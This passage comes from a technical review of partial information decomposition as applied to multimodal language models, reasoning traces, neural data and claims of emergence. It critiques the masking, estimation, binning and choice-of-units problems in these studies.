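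With almost no information from the image alone, all the text's information is unique to it, and synergy is simply the information gained by adding the image:

synergy = I(answer; image, text) − I(answer; text)

The long dispute over redundancy therefore makes almost no difference for the four-option datasets. POPE is an exception because its image-only predictions appeared to carry information. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B on POPE, the reported values would allow synergy from 0.22 to 0.59 bits, depending on the measure.

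The formula also shows why removing the image is a weak check of the decomposition. Synergy measures how predictions change when noise replaces the image, and the loss of accuracy measures how answers change when the image is removed, so the two are nearly the same experiment. Their correlation suggests that noise is a reasonable substitute for a missing image, but it doesn't suggest that PID adds much to what we learn by removing the image.

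### What a model does when an input is missing

Synergy is what remains after subtracting the text's information, so it depends on how the model behaves when the image is noise. Both teams acknowledge that masking only approximates a model with one input. Masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, and its text-only predictions may also have little to do with the answers it gives when it has the image.

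Fang and colleagues calculate the text's information as the average of

Σ p(y | text) log₂ [p(y | text) / p(y)]

over all the questions. Here p(y | text) is the prediction with the image masked, but p(y) is the average prediction with both inputs. The formula therefore measures how far the masked predictions are from the model's usual mix of answers. It does not check whether they help predict the actual answers.

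Suppose two models give identical, fully confident answers when they see the image, and those answers are spread evenly over four options across the questions. With the image masked, the first model gives every option 25%, while the second always chooses A. The formula assigns the first model 2 bits of synergy and no text-unique information, and assigns the second the reverse. But a prediction that is always A carries no information, and the two models behave identically whenever the image is present.

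A similar tendency could explain the redundancy on POPE. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 80% whenever either input was missing, and its normal answers were half yes and half no, each input would appear to provide 0.28 bits.

Xiu and colleagues describe a case that fits this objection. Given a map and asked to name the state, a Gemma 3 model correctly chose Massachusetts, but with the image masked it strongly favoured Vermont. The decomposition showed high information unique to the text and no synergy. They interpret this as the image correcting a language bias without the model fusing the two inputs. A simpler explanation is that the estimate counted the wrong text-only guess, Vermont, as information about the answer, Massachusetts.

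The contrast between families could therefore have two causes. Gemma 3 may rely on the text even when it has the image, or it may guess confidently when the image is missing. The small loss of accuracy without images favours the first explanation, if those accuracies are correct. Researchers could distinguish between the two by pairing each question with many other real images, instead of noise, and averaging the model's predictions. That average would show how well the text alone predicts the model's answers.

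Both teams varied settings such as the confidence threshold and how they summarised the embeddings, and the results hardly changed. These tests don't address the masking problem, because they leave the masked predictions the same or nearly the same.

### Keeping the question in place

The main experiment by Fang and colleagues avoids one part of the problem. They studied models that accept video, sound and text, and treated the video and sound as the two sources. The model always had the question, so it could use either source alone to choose an answer.

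On questions about music videos that were meant to require both sight and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B had 1.42 bits of information unique to the video, 0.65 bits unique to the sound and 0.32 bits of synergy. So visual information can be mostly unique when the model sees the question, although it was almost never unique when the researchers masked the question. The sizes of the three values are doubtful because they add up to 2.39 bits, and a four-option answer can carry at most 2 bits. But removing the sound lowered accuracy only from 62% to 58%, which supports the conclusion that the model relied mainly on the video.

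They also used PID estimates for individual questions to weight examples when fine-tuning vision-language models. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy on MMStar reached 64.3%, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% with a simpler rule based on how much the image sharpened the model's prediction. The advantage over the simpler rule was small but statistically significant. In Gemma 3 12B, the PID weighting lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%.

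### Where and when synergy appears

Xiu and colleagues followed the information through each model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. They left out two of six models because the lens gave no meaningful predictions for them. The other four had little information in the early layers. It appeared in the middle to late layers, and text-unique information then grew until the second-to-last layer. At the last layer, text-unique information fell and synergy jumped. InternVL3 2B was an exception, because its text-unique information kept rising.

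Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMStar and MMMU in two of the same models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, though the late rise in synergy was weaker on MMMU. Neither result proves that the models combine the inputs at the last layer. Training fits the output step only to that layer, so earlier layers may already hold the combined information in a form the lens cannot decode.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) also analysed LLaVA-1.5 7B but found little synergy at the last layer. Their sources were the model's internal activity at the image positions and at the question positions, and they used a Gaussian estimator with I_min. On average, 82% of the information was unique to the question positions and about 6% was synergy. They give the synergy as below 2% in their abstract, which does not match their table.

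The two results can both be correct. Attention lets the question positions collect information from the image, so by the last layer their activity may include much of the image information. The "language-unique" information would then be located at the question positions but could have come from the image. Wu and colleagues propose this explanation and tested it in LLaVA-1.6 7B by blocking attention from the question to the image. If the information unique to the question positions had come from the image by that route, we would expect it to fall, but for questions about relations between objects it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. They attribute the rise to compensation by later layers. They also advise against taking the absolute values literally, and 22 bits would be enough to distinguish about four million equally likely answers.

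Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and analysed four saved copies from each of two training stages. The first stage trains only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. The second, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model on questions and answers about images. Synergy and text-unique information stayed low throughout the first stage and rose in the second. The largest part became synergy in the 7B model and text-unique information in the 13B model.

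The team concludes that the models learn to combine the inputs during instruction tuning. They may instead learn to answer with an option letter. The language model had acquired its general knowledge before either stage, yet its text-unique information was also negligible at first. The 0.3 rule would produce this negligible value if the model gave the letters little probability. Fang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so the result comes from one model design.

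### Repeated and incorrect reasoning steps

Researchers can also treat a model's written reasoning as a source. Halder, Zhang and Dutta proposed this in *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition* as a way to find repeated and incorrect steps. In their longer paper, *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, the two sources are the current step and all the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. A step is repetitive if redundancy is clearly larger than both the step's unique information and the synergy.

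One solution provides only one observation, so they asked another language model to write up to 50 versions with different numbers but the same steps. They converted each step to an embedding and sorted the embeddings into ten clusters. On a benchmark in which annotators had marked redundant steps, PID was right 61.9% of the time. It beat two alternatives that were about as accurate as a coin flip, the similarity between steps (51.6%) and a simpler information measure (48.4%).

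Fifty versions are also very few for this calculation. The rule that Lorenz and colleagues derived from simulations would require about 4,000 observations for ten clusters per variable, even with bias correction. In a worked example with 1,000 versions, synergy at one step rose from 0.12 to 0.34 bits when the researchers used 20 clusters instead of ten, which is what sampling bias would produce.

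The number of repetitive steps correlated strongly with solution length, at 0.73 to 0.95 for three models on school-level maths problems. Part of this correlation is automatic, because longer solutions usually have more steps to count. The researchers also averaged over solutions of similar length before calculating the correlation, which tends to raise it.

The evidence that the method can detect errors is weaker. Halder and colleagues added random errors to known steps and found that a step's unique information fell as its errors became more frequent. They had already proved that independent noise cannot increase this quantity. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but it does not show that the method can find a mistake in a solution when nobody knows where it is. It also does not compare the method with a simpler detector.

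## Which practices carry over to artificial networks

Studies of artificial networks have run into problems that neuroscientists already knew about, including too few observations, missing null models and reliance on a single redundancy measure. Most of the neuroscientists' safeguards also work in artificial networks, and many are easier to apply there. Researchers in both fields still find it difficult to measure information in continuous activity and to decide which parts of a system to treat as the sources.

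### Habits worth keeping

Stating the target is easy and prevents false contradictions. The slice and mouse results on connected neurons conflict only if nobody says what the synergy is about. Rebbin and colleagues use an AND gate to show how the choice of target affects synergy. When the output is the target, the two inputs have 0.5 bits of synergy under I_min, MMI or BROJA. When one input is the target, and the sources are the other input and the output, synergy falls to 0.189 bits. They advise choosing sources that cause changes in the target. Neuroscientists often don't know which way cause and effect run, but in an artificial network the order of the layers shows it. Researchers still have to choose a target, such as the next layer's activity, the correct answer or the answer the model gives.

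Null models matter because synergy can appear without any interaction, as it did in Varley's time-shifted brain recordings. Artificial networks allow a wider range of controls than brain recordings do. Researchers can compare a trained network with an untrained one, or pair one attention head's activity on one text with another head's activity on a different text.

An untrained network differs from a trained one in many ways at once, however. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) separated some of these differences in image-recognition networks by starting with random weights and copying one property of the trained weights at a time. It measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Copying the directions that the trained layer reads from and writes to (its singular vectors) improved reconstruction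 in 11 of 13 networks, while copying how strongly the layer amplifies each direction tended to make it worse. Comparing only trained and random layers would have mixed these opposing effects. A study of synergy could, for example, preserve how widely each head spreads its attention but randomise the information it passes on.

A second redundancy measure is useful only if it could give a different result from the first. With the pyramidal cells, the measures gave opposite results on whether a drug lowered or raised redundancy. Riedl and Rosas recommend a second measure from a different family, but one of their main examples, a study of cooperating AI agents, uses I_min and MMI, which both compare only amounts of information. BROJA would be a stricter check. Riedl and Rosas also recommend first running the whole analysis on small systems with known answers, including one with only unique information,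 where MMI and BROJA give different results.

Researchers should also report synergy both in bits and as a fraction of another quantity. In the slices, the relationship between feedback and synergy was positive by one measure and negative by the other. When the total information changes, researchers also need to compare synergy with its value in random systems that have the same total. In people taking psychedelics, this comparison showed a relative rise in synergy that neither measure had revealed. It would also suit comparisons between layers or training checkpoints, because their totals probably differ too. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not compare synergy with random systems in this way when they ranked attention heads.

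The four slice papers used the same 25 recordings, so the later recordings from macaques added more than a fifth paper on the slices would have. Fresh data means something different for an artificial network. Running new text through the same network is like recording the same animal for another day. Training the network again from a different random start is closer to recording another animal, and changing the architecture or training data is closer to studying another species. Retraining matters because the result can differ from one trained network to the next. In the model of the claustrum, only 5 of 100 trained networks developed the group of units the researchers were looking for.

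### What networks make unnecessary and possible

Much of the work in the neural studies went into finding out which cells affected which, and the researchers still could not record most of the cells. In an artificial network, the weights specify every connection and software can record every unit, so researchers do not need to infer the wiring or guess at hidden inputs. But a weight shows only that one unit can affect another, so they still have to find out whether it does on a given input.

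Neuroscientists occasionally get close to this situation. In *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions*, Wollstadt, Rathbun and colleagues (2022) studied a connection in cats between a cell in the retina and a cell in the thalamus, using recordings from both. They asked whether the connection favours predictable or surprising input. They reasoned that when the retinal cell's past predicts its present well, more information should cross if the connection favours predictable input, and less if it favours surprises. The data supported a preference for predictable input. PID added further evidence, because most of the transferred information came from the retina regardless of the thalamic cell's own state. Even here, the analysis left out the thalamic cell's other inputs, from the cortex and from inhibitory neurons.

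Data are also much easier to collect from artificial networks. For two heads with eight activity levels each and a target with 50 outcomes, the rule that Lorenz and colleagues derived from simulations requires 4 × 50 × 8² = 12,800 observations. A language model can process that many texts, which is more than the number of trials a mouse will complete in a session. Researchers can take one token from each text, since neighbouring tokens are not independent. Data are still limited for some questions, because a benchmark may contain only a few hundred items.

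A language model also gives its probabilities directly, so researchers don't have to estimate them by counting. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses these probabilities to decompose the information that two passages provide about a later one. It varies which of the two passages the model can attend to, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the later passage. Suppose that probability is 1/16 with neither earlier passage visible, 1/8 with either one alone and 1/2 with both. Each earlier passage alone provides 1 bit and the two together provide 3 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 1 bit.

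Hiding a passage in this way avoids replacing it with noise, which the vision-language studies did with images. But the results describe the model's predictions, which may be poor when part of a text is missing. Splitting the 3 bits fully also still requires a redundancy measure.

### Continuous activations and the information bottleneck

Every decomposition starts from mutual information, which can be infinite in a deterministic network with continuous activations. Suppose a neuron halves an input that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its exact output reveals the exact input, which would take infinitely many bits to write down. Rounding the output into bins makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on the bin width. The output lies between 0 and 0.5, so bins 0.1 wide give 5 possible values and 2.32 bits, while bins 0.01 wide give 50 possible values and 5.64 bits.

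The result also depends on scale. If the neuron's output doubled and the next layer halved its weights, the network's answers would not change, but the output would fill ten of the wider bins and give 3.32 bits.

This problem was central to a long dispute over the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps information about the label and discards the rest of the input. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that training has two phases, in which layers first quickly gain information about the label, then slowly lose information about the input. Many researchers found this attractive because the second phase, compression, might explain why deep networks perform well on new data.

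Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same compression. The network's neurons used the tanh function, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1, and the analysis divided that range into 30 bins. When they switched to ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged, the compression disappeared. They traced the difference to the bins. As weights grow during training, tanh outputs move towards −1 and 1, until nearly all fall into the two end bins and each neuron appears to carry only about 1 bit. They also found networks that performed well on new data without compressing.

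In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explained that a fall in the binned value means the network has moved inputs of the same class closer together. The original network had 4,096 equally likely inputs. With tanh neurons and almost any weights, each input produces a slightly different output, so every layer always has the full 12 bits of information about the input, and the true value cannot fall during training.

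Their remedy was to add random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. Later layers cannot recover information lost in this noise. On handwritten digits, a network made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with a moderate amount and 86 with twice that amount. In some of the noisy networks, information about the input fell during training, and its changes followed the clustering. Shwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the noisy network as a good proxy for the original one.

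Researchers now disagree less about whether compression occurs than about whether it matters. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, so the information is finite without any rounding afterwards. Compression was common, but it went with better performance in some networks and worse performance in others. The correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and architecture.

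They also showed that with 10,000 images, counting states gives reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten binary neurons. In wider layers, each image may produce a different pattern, which caps the estimate at about log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value is. They calculated that an earlier analysis of networks with 8-bit activations would have needed about 10³⁵ samples for a layer of eight neurons.

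The problem is worse for PID than for mutual information alone. If each input gives a neuron a different output, the neuron's exact value identifies the input and therefore the correct label. Any two such neurons are then completely redundant, with no unique information or synergy. Only limiting the precision can give a different result. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) makes the general point that finite information values usually require an added choice, such as bins or noise.

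The best way to divide activations into discrete levels is one that the network itself uses. Ehrlich and colleagues did this by restricting neurons to a few levels during both training and analysis. For networks that researchers cannot retrain, they can instead measure what a particular decoder recovers, as Spiridonov and colleagues did. Rescaling a layer then doesn't change the result, because a linear decoder can undo it. But their score is not Shannon information, because it gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, and larger decoders can recover more.

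### Synergy from a sum

The choice of units can change a decomposition even when every mutual information is finite and exact. Suppose two sources are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the target is their sum plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The target then has variance 3. Knowing both sources leaves a variance of 1, so together they give ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits about the target. Knowing one source leaves a variance of 2, because the other source acts as noise, so each gives ½ log₂ 1.5 = 0.29 bits. Under MMI, redundancy is 0.29 bits and synergy is the remaining 0.50 bits.

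The same system can also be described with two new sources, the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new sources are also independent with a variance of 1, and together they contain the same information as the old ones. But all 0.79 bits about the target are now unique to the sum, because the difference contains no information about the target.

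| Rotation of the axes | Redundancy, bits | Unique to one source, bits | Synergy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22.5 degrees | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 45 degrees | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |

A different redundancy measure would not solve the problem. The limits that Van Santen and colleagues describe imply that every non-negative measure gives between 0.21 and 0.50 bits of synergy before the rotation and none after it. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026) defines synergy as the distance between the real system and the closest blend of two simpler models, each with a direct link to the target from only one of the sources. For the sum, this definition also gives synergy before the rotation (0.34 bits) and none after it.

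The example resembles what happens in a transformer. Attention heads add their outputs to a shared running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Two heads that write independent information can therefore appear synergistic about that total just because the model adds their outputs. The residual stream also has no natural axes, because rotating it would leave the model's predictions unchanged if the weights that write to it and read from it were adjusted to match.

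Some units are less arbitrary than others. Each head has its own attention pattern, and each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, so they are distinct parts of the network's computation. If a researcher uses a head's whole output vector as one source, the decomposition changes only when information is mixed between sources, and not when the axes inside the head are rotated, because the vector still carries the same information.

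Neuroscientists face the same problem, because their units depend on the electrode or scanner they use. Rebbin and colleagues point out that synergy was higher within cortical columns than between them in fine-probe recordings from monkey visual cortex, whereas it increased with distance in fMRI data. The units in the two methods differ enormously in size, although the methods also differ in timescale and task.

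Learned features are a possible solution. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe such a feature in words, which makes it an appealing source for PID. However, none of the language model decompositions discussed so far used these features as sources.

Using sparse autoencoder features would not settle the choice of units, because the features depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can behave well without learning reproducible features. It also cites a study titled "Unstable features, reproducible subspaces", which suggests a possible solution. If different training runs find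 the same group of directions but divide it into features differently, researchers could use the whole group as one source. Otherwise, they should at least repeat the decomposition with several autoencoders.

### Testing for interaction directly

When a target is the sum of two sources, raising one source by 1 raises the target by 1 whatever the value of the other, so the sources do not interact in the ordinary sense. The sum still has synergy because someone who sees only one source cannot tell how much of the target came from the other. Statistical synergy depends on what an observer can predict, so it can exist without a causal interaction, which depends on what happens when someone changes the parts.

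In a network, researchers can test for interaction by disabling two heads separately and together:

interaction = output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

To test whether two attention heads interact, researchers can run the network with both heads, with each head alone, and with neither, then subtract the two single-head outputs from the sum of the other two. If each head adds 1 to the output, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the output is 1 only when both heads work, as in an AND gate, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This test is far harder in a brain, where experimenters cannot replay exactly the same moment with and without each cell.

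Whether two attention heads interact can depend on how researchers measure the output. Suppose the log-odds of a word are −4 with neither head, and each head adds 2. The heads do not interact on the log-odds scale. But the word's probability is 1.8% with neither head, 11.9% with one and 50% with both, which gives an interaction of 28 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale beforehand, just as they need to choose a redundancy measure.

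Observed data can also hide an interaction. If the two inputs to an AND gate always agree, each one predicts the output perfectly, so PID gives 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Setting the inputs separately would show that the gate computes AND. But in a network, this would also create input combinations that don't normally occur, and we may learn little from its response to them about how it normally works.

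The ablations in language models show that heads ranked high for synergy matter, but not that they interact. Testing selected pairs of heads as described above would address whether they do.

### Whether synergy is a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas argued in October 2026 that researchers should ground claims of emergence in AI in information decomposition. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. An advantage of this criterion is that data can contradict a claim of emergence. For example, components that are exact copies of one another cannot have synergy, however impressive the system is.

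Ten months earlier, Rebbin and colleagues had warned that functional interpretations of synergy in brains "often outpace principled arguments", and the warning applies equally to AI. Riedl and Rosas give much of the same practical advice, including the use of null models and interventions. They state that observed synergy does not establish a causal interaction, and they acknowledge that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use.

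The disagreement is over what we can conclude from positive synergy. The criterion as written makes synergy necessary for emergence, but Riedl and Rosas treat any synergy above zero as sufficient when they apply it to teams of people and AI. By that standard, the sum of two independent numbers would be emergent, but would no longer be after the axes were rotated.

Their example of cooperating AI agents shows that this is a practical concern. In an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One test of emergence measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts what each agent's current guess predicts by itself. The scores were significantly above zero.

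Agents that ignore one another can also pass this test. Suppose ten agents' guesses are independent with a variance of 1, and each agent then changes its guess by a random amount with a variance of 0.1. The group's current total gives 1.73 bits about its next total, while each agent's current guess gives 0.07 bits about it, so the score is 1.04 bits. Comparing the result with data shuffled in time would not reveal the problem, because shuffling destroys the total's predictability along with any coordination.

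The experiment's other test measures synergy between pairs of agents about their joint next guesses. With MMI, this score can be positive simply because each agent is predictable on its own, as with two unconnected brain regions. Riedl used a null model designed to account for each signal's similarity to its own past, which may remove part of this effect. The differences in scores between randomly assigned instructions are stronger evidence than the positive scores themselves, because every condition involved simple addition.

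If an AI's reply reminds someone of a fact they already knew, Riedl and Rosas count the resulting information as synergy by definition, because it did not appear in the person's answers when they worked alone. This use of the term is consistent, but many people would call the effect help with remembering rather than emergence.

Rebbin and colleagues' own paper has the problem it describes. They associate synergy with computation and redundancy with communication, and they list as a main lesson of the slice studies that feedback reduces synergy. But the direction of that effect depended on how Sherrill and colleagues normalised synergy.

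Information decomposition is therefore more useful for stating a claim of emergence precisely, and sometimes ruling it out, than for confirming it. A positive result would be more convincing if researchers also fitted a model in which the parts only add their contributions, and calculated how much synergy it produces. Riedl and Rosas suggest a related comparison, between models with increasingly complex interactions, for claims about mechanisms. Such a comparison would be just as useful for claims about emergence, because only synergy beyond what addition produces could be a sign that the parts work together.
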